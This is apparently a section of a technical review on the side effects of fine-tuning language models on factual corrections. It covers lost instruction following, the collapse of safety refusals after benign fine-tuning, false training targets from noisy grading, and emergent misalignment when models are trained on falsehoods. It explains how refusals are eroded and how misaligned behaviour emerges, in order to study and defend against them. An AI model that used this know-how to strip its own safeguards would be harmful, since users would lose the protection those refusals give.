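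In mathematics and reasoning, brevity can directly cause errors. A language model solves a long problem partly by writing down intermediate results that it can use when producing later tokens, and a 42-word solution has room for few of them. But length and accuracy would be correlated even if length had no effect on accuracy, because a training method that keeps a model close to its initial state will preserve both the length of its answers and their accuracy.

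Comparing responses of similar length helps to separate the two explanations. Shi and colleagues took the questions that each initial model had answered correctly and grouped the new responses by length relative to the old ones. When standard fine-tuning cut a response to less than a quarter of its former length, the model failed 79% of the time on IFEval, 93% on MATH-500 and 95% on BIG-Bench Hard. When the length stayed about the same, it still failed 43%, 41% and 27% of the time, compared with 20%, 17% and 15% across all 60 models. Length therefore doesn't account for all the harm from standard fine-tuning, although the 43% and 41% figures come from only 28 and 17 responses. Responses much longer than the original also failed more often.

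Another variant in the same study mixed in an outside dataset's answers to general prompts. Its mathematics solutions kept their full length, but their score still fell by 4.3 points.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion, and it involved no new facts to memorise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, studied faithfulness, meaning how well an answer keeps to what a supplied text supports. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on people's shared conversations with ChatGPT, to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles. The target answers in the three datasets averaged 6, 23 and 76 tokens, compared with 305 in a typical collection of instruction data. The model became more faithful to the passages, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%.

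Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 gave replies lower scores merely because they were short. When they kept only requests for which the response had hardly changed in length, the score still fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% on a wider sample. Length may therefore explain a good part of the decline, but probably less than half. The requests they kept may differ from the rest, for instance because they already called for a short answer.

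Instruction training also reduced faithfulness. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B first on the passage tasks and then on instruction data, its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts for the passage tasks explicitly told it to add no outside information. The loss of instruction following caused by training on the passage tasks can't be a side effect of storing unknown facts, because every answer was in the supplied text. A developer should therefore expect some loss of instruction following even from corrections that the model has already partly learned.

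Training on short answers doesn't always shorten a model's replies. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), Phi-3-mini was trained to be more concise, using small added matrices and 100 passes over human-written answers, but its responses grew about 25% longer relative to the target answers. The paper suggests that the training may have been too slight to change the model's behavior, or that it may have disrupted the model's ability to stop at the right point. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), training LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on trivia questions made its answers both shorter and more uniform. The average length fell from 7.1 tokens to 4.7, and the standard deviation from 4.3 to 1.6. Putting example short answers in the prompt also reduced the average, to 5.9, but left the spread unchanged. The tests covered only questions of the same kind as those used in training.

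### Why MMLU barely moved

A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the corrections did no damage, because Shi and colleagues scored it without having the model write anything. The scoring program shows the model a question with four options, supplies the beginning of an answer, and counts the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice.

Suppose the correct letter, B, has a probability of 0.04, the other three letters have 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.93 goes to tokens that aren't options. The model would rarely write "B" in a free response, but the program marks the question as correct because B is the most probable of the four letters. This scoring can't detect whether a model stops too soon, ignores the requested format or skips its working.

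The stable score suggests that the models could still recognise the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues found damage to existing knowledge, but their questions were not multiple choice, and stopping training after a few passes through the data avoided most of the damage. Here, a single pass was enough to ruin the models' instruction following, so early stopping may protect behaviour much less than it protects facts.

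*HyperRepair* (2026) notes that gains and losses can also cancel out, leaving the average unchanged. MMLU requires no written reasoning, so a stable score is weak evidence that a model can still solve a long problem.

### Is the ability lost or only unused?

Shi and colleagues favour the view that a fine-tuned model keeps its ability to follow instructions but stops using it. They cite a 2024 paper on implicit inference by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan as evidence that forgetting often reflects a change in how a model responds instead of a loss of capability. If they are right, a small intervention might restore instruction following, whereas the developer would have to reteach an ability that fine-tuning had erased.

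Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as where a person was born. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

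To find out whether the knowledge was gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved throughout this training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Because the retraining included nothing about the people in the test, a copy could answer correctly only if it still stored the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. They call this "spurious forgetting". In their terms, the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task.

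With lower learning rates, the sudden fall came later, after 600 or 1,000 steps, so unstable early training didn't cause it. The fall was much milder when the model had to learn about only 20 or 200 new people at a time, so a developer with a short list of errors may see less damage than one with thousands.

Zheng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a layer turns inputs X into outputs Y = WX, and fine-tuning changes its weights by ΔW, where WᵀΔW = 0. The outputs then shift by ΔW·X, and

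Yᵀ(ΔW·X) = XᵀWᵀΔW·X = 0.

The shift is orthogonal to all the old outputs, so the old pattern is still present and later training could undo the shift. In a stack of L layers, these shifts add up, and the bound on their total grows with L. The proof covers only simplified linear layers. The measurements compare weight changes from different stages of training with one another, which is related to testing whether WᵀΔW = 0 but not the same, so they only partly support the explanation.

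Recalling a birthplace is also a much simpler skill than writing a letter under three constraints. There is less evidence from full chat models. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight different tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and rebounded while it was learning later ones. They also saw refusals of harmful requests disappear and return after a handful of examples. Even without fine-tuning, a model can become much less helpful while plainly still having the information it needs. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that telling chat models to avoid commas, or adding a similarly trivial condition, cut the number of factual claims in their answers by about half.

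Other results suggest that unused abilities can eventually be lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on a version of the grammar with some rules deleted. Early in this second phase, the network could relearn most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network could learn them. This advantage shrank as the second phase continued and eventually disappeared. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable, even with the best training.

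Much of a model's ability to follow instructions probably survives a short round of training on factual corrections. Shi and colleagues didn't test this directly. A developer could test it with Zheng and colleagues' method, by briefly retraining the corrected model on a few general instructions and then giving it kinds of instruction that were absent from the retraining. If it follows those as well as the initial model did, the corrections hadn't removed the ability. The retraining must be short, because a long one could teach the skill again.

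Zheng and colleagues propose freezing the layers nearest the input, where they found weight changes most disruptive. In the biography experiment, freezing these layers and stopping once the model had learned about the new people raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Several established methods that store no old data reached at most 22% while still learning the new facts. Keeping a fifth of the old questions in the training mix raised accuracy on the original people to 77%.

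Freezing is harder to use when the purpose is to teach facts. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 facts in ten batches, then tested it on all of them at the end, in both the original wording and reworded form.

| Layers frozen | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 58% |
| Bottom one, after the first batch | 71% | 64% |
| Bottom two, after the first batch | 71% | 69% |
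| Bottom three, after the first batch | 56% | 42% |
| Bottom three, from the start | 54% | 41% |
| Bottom six, from the start | 51% | 43% |

Freezing one or two layers helped the model keep facts from earlier batches, but freezing more stopped it from learning the facts properly. On the eight-task sequence, which required less new knowledge, freezing three layers from the start raised the average score from 47% to 53%. The settings that best protect a model's existing behaviour may therefore also leave it least able to learn the corrections.

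## Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, two collections of ordinary requests and responses. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although their safety training still had some effect.

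Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, not factual corrections. Most later studies also trained models on general instructions or mathematics, so they offer only indirect evidence about training a model on its own factual errors.

### What happened to newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned newer chat models and used a judge model to measure the share of requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, that drew an unsafe response. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the share rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on Dolly had a similar effect. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the increase. In versions of Llama first trained on 256 or roughly 10,000 further safety examples, the share rose from 0% to 86% and 60%, respectively.

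Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as mild by comparison. This description fits Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 74% to 70%, better than Llama, whose score fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28%, little better than guessing. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely changed after training on 9,600 factual questions. Guo and colleagues' training was therefore probably much harsher, and a gentler run might also do less harm to refusals.

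In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller chat models on 520 harmful requests. A judge model rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They trained either all the weights or only LoRA matrices, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
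|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| General instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |

Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama show no increase. Training on mathematics did the most damage to Qwen and the least to Llama. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) reports a similar contrast in its safety tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on school mathematics, but only 49.6% after the same training on Alpaca. A developer therefore can't infer one dataset's effect from another's, or assume that a result for one model holds for another.

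### Nothing in the loss protects refusals

A set of factual corrections contains no refusals, so the model could stop refusing altogether without raising the loss.

The corrections can also weaken refusals, because each one teaches the model to start its reply with an answer. Suppose someone asks the initial model how to sabotage the Port Ansel lamp. The model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "I'm", the start of an apology, and 0.05 to "The", the start of an answer. These odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, between the two tokens' scores. If thousands of corrections that begin with "The" close this gap, the model becomes as likely to answer as to refuse. With greedy decoding, the model switches from refusing to answering as soon as the gap changes sign, so the refusal rate can drop suddenly even if the scores change smoothly.

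However, a lack of refusals in the data doesn't always cause much harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions, using either the datasets' original answers or answers the model had generated itself. The model was far less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones, and one pass through Dolly with its own answers even made it slightly safer.

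There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the answers y are samples from the model's own distribution p_θ, the average gradient of their log-probability is

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. At the start of training, such answers don't push the weights consistently in any direction. Corrections do, since a question enters the error set only if the model answered it differently.

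Some researchers attribute weaker refusals to gradient conflict, in which the training steps that reduce the loss on the new data oppose the steps that would preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on either random Alpaca examples or the ones that conflicted least. The random examples raised the rate of unsafe responses to 76%, and the low-conflict examples raised it to 53% or 67%, depending on how they measured conflict. Less conflict meant less damage in most comparisons, but even the low-conflict examples weakened refusals substantially.

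### Refusals may depend on a fragile route to the output

Guo and colleagues argue that a model's internal representations already distinguish harmful requests from others after pre-training, and that safety training mainly connects these representations to refusals. They call this connection "routing" and say its weak point is a few directions in the weights of the last layers, where even an unrelated update can disturb it.

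To find the sensitive directions, they estimated the Fisher information matrix,

F = (1/N) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ, with g_i = ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x_i),

where x_i is a harmful request and y_i is a refusal. For a direction v of unit length, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the refusals changes as the weights move along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which a small step has the greatest effect, and its eigenvalue measures what Guo and colleagues call sharpness. They computed a matrix for each block of weights. The top directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions.

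Extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then increased it elevenfold in part of the last layer, where the sharpness for science questions rose by only a fifth. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the pathway that produces refusals had become fragile.

The sharpness may partly result from the loss of refusals. Gradients shrink as a model's probability for the target approaches one, so gradients on refusals are small when a model has just learned to refuse and larger once it has stopped. Guo and colleagues also took the requests for this measurement from the safety training set. Together, these factors would make some flattening and later sharpening likely whatever the mechanism, but they don't readily explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last ones sharpened.

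They also passed the model's intermediate states through its output layer to see which words scored highest at each layer. As in the lamp example, they measured a gap, here by subtracting the highest score of any compliance word from the highest score of any refusal word. In the safety-trained model, the gap became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further, so the signal to comply outweighed the signal to refuse.

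Guo and colleagues then copied the final layer's activation from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the original gap. They conclude that the last layer causes the change, but this copy would carry over nearly any change in the first word, wherever in the network it began, because a model does almost nothing after its last layer except convert the activation into word scores.

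The best evidence for routing is how easily refusals were restored. Ten safety examples reduced unsafe responses to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without further training, lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 86% to 35% in one of the safety-trained Llama models and from 60% to 2% in the other. These changes seem too small to have taught the models to recognise harm from scratch. However, Guo and colleagues didn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, and an opening apology makes a refusal likely whatever the question.

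### Curvature could bend training towards lost refusals

If refusals depend on only a few of the billions of directions in a model's weight space, an unrelated update should almost always change the weights very little along those directions. A random update to n weights has, on average, d/n of its squared length in any d chosen directions. For ten directions and three billion weights, that is about three parts in a billion.

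Springer and colleagues argue that real training reaches these directions because its path curves. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, both measured at the initial model. After a short training time t with very small steps, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g.

The term −t g may avoid the sensitive directions completely. The term ½ t² H g describes how the path bends as the gradient changes along it, and the bend can lead into them. Suppose it does so with strength a, so that the weights move a distance ½at² along one sensitive direction. The safety loss, measured as the KL divergence between the initial and current models' responses to harmful requests, grows with the square of that distance:

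safety loss ≈ ½ λ (½ a t²)² = λ a² t⁴ / 8,

where λ is the curvature of the safety loss in that direction. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive direction from the start, the distance would grow in proportion to t, and doubling the time would multiply the loss by only four.

The result holds only early in training. It requires safety to depend on a few sharply curved directions in parameter space, the initial gradient to be nearly orthogonal to them, and the training path to bend towards them. The main proof also assumes that the model behaves ideally on safety before fine-tuning.

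Experiments support parts of this theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. They calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly lower for ordinary datasets than for most of the datasets that did severe damage. Under LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness in the same way. The score depends only on where the weights ended up, so it can't show whether the path bent. They thought measuring the bend would take too much computation, and their experiments didn't test the fourth-power law.

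### Where the explanations disagree

In both the routing and curvature accounts, refusals depend on a small number of directions. The explanations differ on the state of the model before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues assume that safety is sharply curved from the start, whereas Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made it flatter and that it sharpened only after further training.

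The explanations also differ on when the damage occurs. If corrections push directly against refusals, it begins with the first step. If curvature is responsible, the damage is very small at first and then grows rapidly. Guo and colleagues found that Llama's rate of unsafe responses was about as high after 100 examples (75%) as after 5,000 (71%), but this doesn't distinguish the explanations because the collapse had already happened by 100 examples. A better test would record the gap between refusal and compliance scores after each of the first few steps. The refusal rate alone wouldn't be enough, since it can fall abruptly even when the gap shrinks steadily.

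The choice of remedy depends partly on which account is right. If the routing account is right, protecting the last layers should help preserve refusals. For other abilities, Zheng and colleagues found changes to the layers near the input most disruptive, so freezing only those layers might protect instruction following while leaving refusals exposed. If the curvature account is right, steering the first update away from the sensitive directions isn't enough, because later updates can bend back towards them, which matters for methods that restrict weight changes, such as RefusalGuard. Adding safety examples to the loss is useful whichever account is right.

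### Experiments closest to factual correction

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether models forget safety training more easily than other training. They trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a question-answering task, and repeated the experiment in reverse order. The question-answering tasks covered school science and common sense, so they are closer to factual correction than general instructions are. Every dataset had 2,261 examples.

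In each cell below, the first number is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on the safety task when it came first, and the second is the loss on the question-answering task when that came first.

| Question-answering task | Labelling toxic statements | Questions about social groups | Responding to safety feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 6.9 / 0.1 | 43.5 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 0.4 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 4.0 / −0.1 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
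| Common sense, yes or no | 38.1 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 7.4 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the safety task than of question answering, losing an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. Part of the difference may arise because accuracy on the yes-or-no questions started at only about 61%, so it couldn't fall far before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. Ung and colleagues chose a model without chat training because refusals would have complicated the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a model can forget how to recognise toxic or biased statements, but it doesn't measure refusals.

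The losses were uneven across social groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the accuracy lost on examples about one group minus the accuracy lost overall. It was highest, at 10.1 points, for labelling statements about Muslims after training on the yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on statements about Muslims also fell the most after training on each of the other two question-answering tasks. A developer who checks only an average safety score would miss these differences between groups.

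Ung and colleagues explain the forgetting with a bound. If training on a second task moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on the first task rises by at most about ½ρ‖Δθ‖², where ρ is the largest curvature of that loss. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the question-answering tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though across only six tasks. This supports Springer and colleagues' assumption that the safety loss is sharply curved. It is also consistent with the flattening that Guo and colleagues measured, because the safety loss could be flatter than it was before safety training and still be more sharply curved than the loss on other skills. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, recovery took little retraining. Retraining on 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, restored most of the lost accuracy.

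Heimann and Jacob worked directly on teaching missing facts. In the correction "The lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891", only the year is new, but standard fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. In their housing-law data, the answers received 5% of the total weight and the legal citations 81%. Group-balanced fine-tuning instead sorts the tokens into K classes, such as answer, citation and other text, and gives each class equal weight:

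L = (1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_{t∈c} ℓ_t,

where n_c is the number of tokens in class c and ℓ_t is the ordinary loss on token t.

One of the tests closely resembles an error set. It contains real figures from housing statutes that a model twice failed to rank above six wrong figures, with a different six each time. Group balancing corrected more of these errors than any other method tested, but it also broke more facts that the model had previously got right. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it fixed an extra 1.73 percentage points of the errors for every extra percentage point of known facts it broke.

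The models in these experiments had no chat training. A separate experiment measured refusals in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after it was trained on school mathematics. In that data, the final number is the answer and the working is the other text.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference (points) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 19.8% | 75.7 | 58.2% |
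| Standard fine-tuning | 81.0% | 7.3% | 73.7 | 68.4% |
| Equal weight for answer and working | 85.7% | 10.2% | 75.5 | 67.4% |
| More weight for the answer | 89.2% | 11.3% | 77.9 | 64.8% |

Standard fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 14.5 points and refusals of harmless prompts by 12.5. Most of the change was therefore a general drop in refusals, and the model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. Equal weighting prevented about a third of the drop on harmful prompts, with little loss of accuracy. Heimann and Jacob expect no such benefit when the answer makes up the whole response. Equal weighting might therefore help if a correction is a full sentence, but not if it is only "1891", because there would be nothing to rebalance.

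### Safety scores vary from run to run

A safety score from a single fine-tuned model can be misleading. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds to vary chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. They then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

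Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times with random sampling, generally more after fine-tuning than before. Sampling more randomly made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

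The choice of test can matter even more. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the initial models gave unsafe responses to 6% or 7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, but one of them did so for 55% of the requests in StrongReject, another set of harmful prompts. Extra safety training cut that figure to about 10%, and fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised it to 53%. On HEx-PHI, fine-tuning made the safety-trained models far worse than the initial model, but on StrongReject it only undid the extra safety training.

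Fraser and colleagues also used an automatic toxicity scorer to measure how harmful the responses to hate speech requests were. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the average toxicity of Mistral's responses, but changed Llama's much less, even though Llama fulfilled more requests. The grader marked one Llama response as fulfilling the request when its content was essentially harmless.

Researchers therefore need repeated runs to show that a remedy works. Heimann and Jacob's equal weighting raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 5 points, roughly half the 9-point gap between Fraser and colleagues' two Llama models. Their result is credible mainly because refusals rose with all five seeds. A developer who trained only one model with each method could easily see a difference of that size by chance.

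## What happens when the corrections are false

Real error sets contain some false corrections, because the process that builds them sometimes marks a right answer as wrong. Fine-tuning on these corrections trains the model to replace right answers with false ones.

### How false targets get into an error set

Suppose a chat model correctly answers that the lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891, but the answer key has 1981 because someone swapped two digits. The answer is marked wrong, and the question enters the error set with 1981 as the correction. The error set therefore has a higher proportion of false answers than the full key, because a question the model can correctly answer is never included if the key is right and almost always included if it is wrong.

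Answer keys also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the keys of five popular factual tests with answers retrieved from the web in July 2025. For time-sensitive questions, 24% to 64% of the keyed answers were outdated. One test still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" lost the point. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test, GPT-4o-mini lost the point for giving the current answer. These figures are approximate, since human reviewers judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers accurate.

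Even when the answer key is correct, a strict grader can reject a right answer because it is less specific than the key's answer or isn't listed in the key (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). This does little harm if the developer takes the training target from the key, because the model trains on a fact it already knew. But if the target depends on the grader's verdict, it can be false, as when the grader wrongly rejects "yes" and the developer therefore writes "no".

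### What a 5% grading error rate does

Suppose a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It flags 450 right answers as errors and catches 950 of the 1,000 real errors. If every flagged answer receives the opposite verdict as its target, 450 of the 1,400 targets are false, or about 32%. In general, with accuracy a and grading error rate e,

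false share = ea ÷ [ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

| Model's accuracy | 2% grading error | 5% grading error | 8% grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 32% | 44% |
| 95% | 28% | 50% | 62% |

The share of false corrections rises with the model's accuracy because a better model makes fewer real errors and gives the grader more right answers to misjudge. A developer who repeats the process after a successful round of corrections will therefore collect a larger share of false corrections the second time.

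The error rates in the table are realistic. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human on 98% of answers to questions with a single correct answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92% accuracy for a judge of short answers.

The assumption that errors are symmetric is weaker. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested GPT-4o on legal questions, 10.8% of all answers were right but marked wrong, and only 0.9% were wrong but marked right. About 28% of the answers marked wrong were actually right. Some of these were just less specific than the official answer, so training on the official answer would not have taught the model anything false.

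A second grader helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it also has a 5% error rate, it would confirm only about 22 of the 450 false flags, along with about 900 real errors, and the false share would drop to about 2%. But graders often make the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging several judges can't remove an error they share.

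### Training a model against what it believes

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) tests whether harmless falsehoods can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment is distinct from the loss of refusals, which true and harmless data can also cause.

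The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B write incorrect answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini scored how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In examples from a smaller model, an answer at the mildest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the worst level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The training data contained only the questions and answers, without the instruction to be wrong. The researchers also trained a control model on correct answers.

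To test what the model believed, they measured the probabilities it gave to one true and five false answers to a multiple-choice question. They also used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to score how true a statement appears to be. To measure misalignment, they had judge models rate replies to two sets of open questions unrelated to the training data.

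After training on mathematics, 4% of replies were misaligned at the mildest level and over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the initial model's disbelief in the training answers, with correlations above 0.8 on one question set and 0.7 on the other. The trained models wrote wrong answers in free text but still preferred the true ones in multiple choice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

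However, the least believable answers were also the most absurd, so this experiment can't separate disbelief from absurdity. Their next one came closer by changing a single fact at a time. They selected 12 facts that the model already held, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis, and built three training sets for each:

- **True:** the model received an account of the real events and a statement that it was certain of them.
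- **Flipped** ("immersive-false" in most of the paper): the model received a description of a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences, and a statement that it knew this to be true.
- **Wrong** ("instructed-false"): the model received an instruction to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, based on the claim that Remain had won, and never to admit that the claim was false.

The model answered 120 questions per fact under these instructions, and the researchers then removed the instructions. They worded the questions to avoid implying either outcome. For example, one was a request for a plan for a weekend in Paris, starting from London. The researchers used filters to discard answers in the false sets that stated the real outcome or hinted that the claim was untrue. Each false set had a matching true control written the same way.

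After training, they measured how strongly the model still held the true fact:

surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false ones) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

All the models trained on wrong sets now stated the falsehood, but those that retained more belief in the true claim were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on the first question set, excluding Pluto, where misalignment was higher than the belief score predicted. The flipped sets caused less misalignment than the wrong sets for all 12 facts on one question set and for 11 on the other. They also usually led the model to represent the false claim as true.

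Screening the training text would not have revealed the difference. A safety classifier and a judge model each flagged at most about 2% of any false set, but at least three quarters of openly harmful advice. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty, distinguished false data from true data but didn't predict which false set would do more damage.

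The gap between the two false sets has another possible explanation. A model instructed to mislead wrote the wrong sets, and some trace of that instruction may have remained in its answers. On the seven facts checked individually, the wrong sets always scored higher for sycophancy, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects the instructions or the misalignment itself. A digit swapped in an answer key carries no such trace, so the results for the wrong sets may overstate the harm from clerical errors.

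The belief account also implies that true corrections could carry the same risk as false ones. If the initial model firmly believes that the lighthouse opened in 1874, then the correct date, 1891, contradicts its belief just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this risk for knowledge updates but have not tested it, because they used only facts that the model already had right. They recommend checking both whether an updated model states the new fact and whether it believes it.

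### Instruction following and refusals after false training

For two of the facts, Brexit and the cannabis law, the researchers also ran standard tests on Qwen3.6-27B, with one training run per set. Models trained on the wrong sets scored about five to eight points lower on IFEval than the true controls, which themselves scored somewhat lower than the initial model. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the initial model's. The loss of instruction following was much smaller than the 45 points Shi and colleagues measured after training on short factual answers, perhaps partly because the answers here varied in length and included drafts and plans.

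Compliance with harmful requests stayed near the bottom of the StrongReject scale and followed no consistent pattern. For Brexit, the model trained on the wrong set scored 0.042 and the control trained on the true set scored 0.020. For the cannabis law, the model trained on the wrong set scored 0.018 and the control 0.038. A model can therefore become misaligned on open-ended questions while its score on a refusal test hardly changes. A developer who suspects that some training targets are false needs both kinds of test.

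### How large a share of false targets does damage

Every answer in the wrong sets rested on the false claim, whereas an error set mixes false targets with true ones. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the mixture. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers incorrect, and had a judge model rate its replies to 100 questions per subject. They also measured how often it gave "evil" replies to unrelated questions. These are the results for obviously incorrect data in three of the subjects:

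| Incorrect training data | Poor or dangerous, code | Poor or dangerous, finance | Poor or dangerous, law | "Evil", finance | "Evil", law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the subject, and they extend the claim to safety in their conclusion. In their results section, however, they call the effects at those levels insignificant, and the table supports this. They may have based the stronger claim on the share of replies rated "excellent", which in finance fell from 89% for the original model to 16% with 10% incorrect data. But they did not fine-tune any model on entirely correct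 data, so fine-tuning itself could have caused the fall.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a lower threshold for one kind of data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 examples, and it became mildly misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75% to have that effect. An internal feature that they associate with a toxic character became more active at only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero.

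One hypothesis is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it. If so, fine-tuning on false dates should do less damage than fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, since an honest person can misremember a date.

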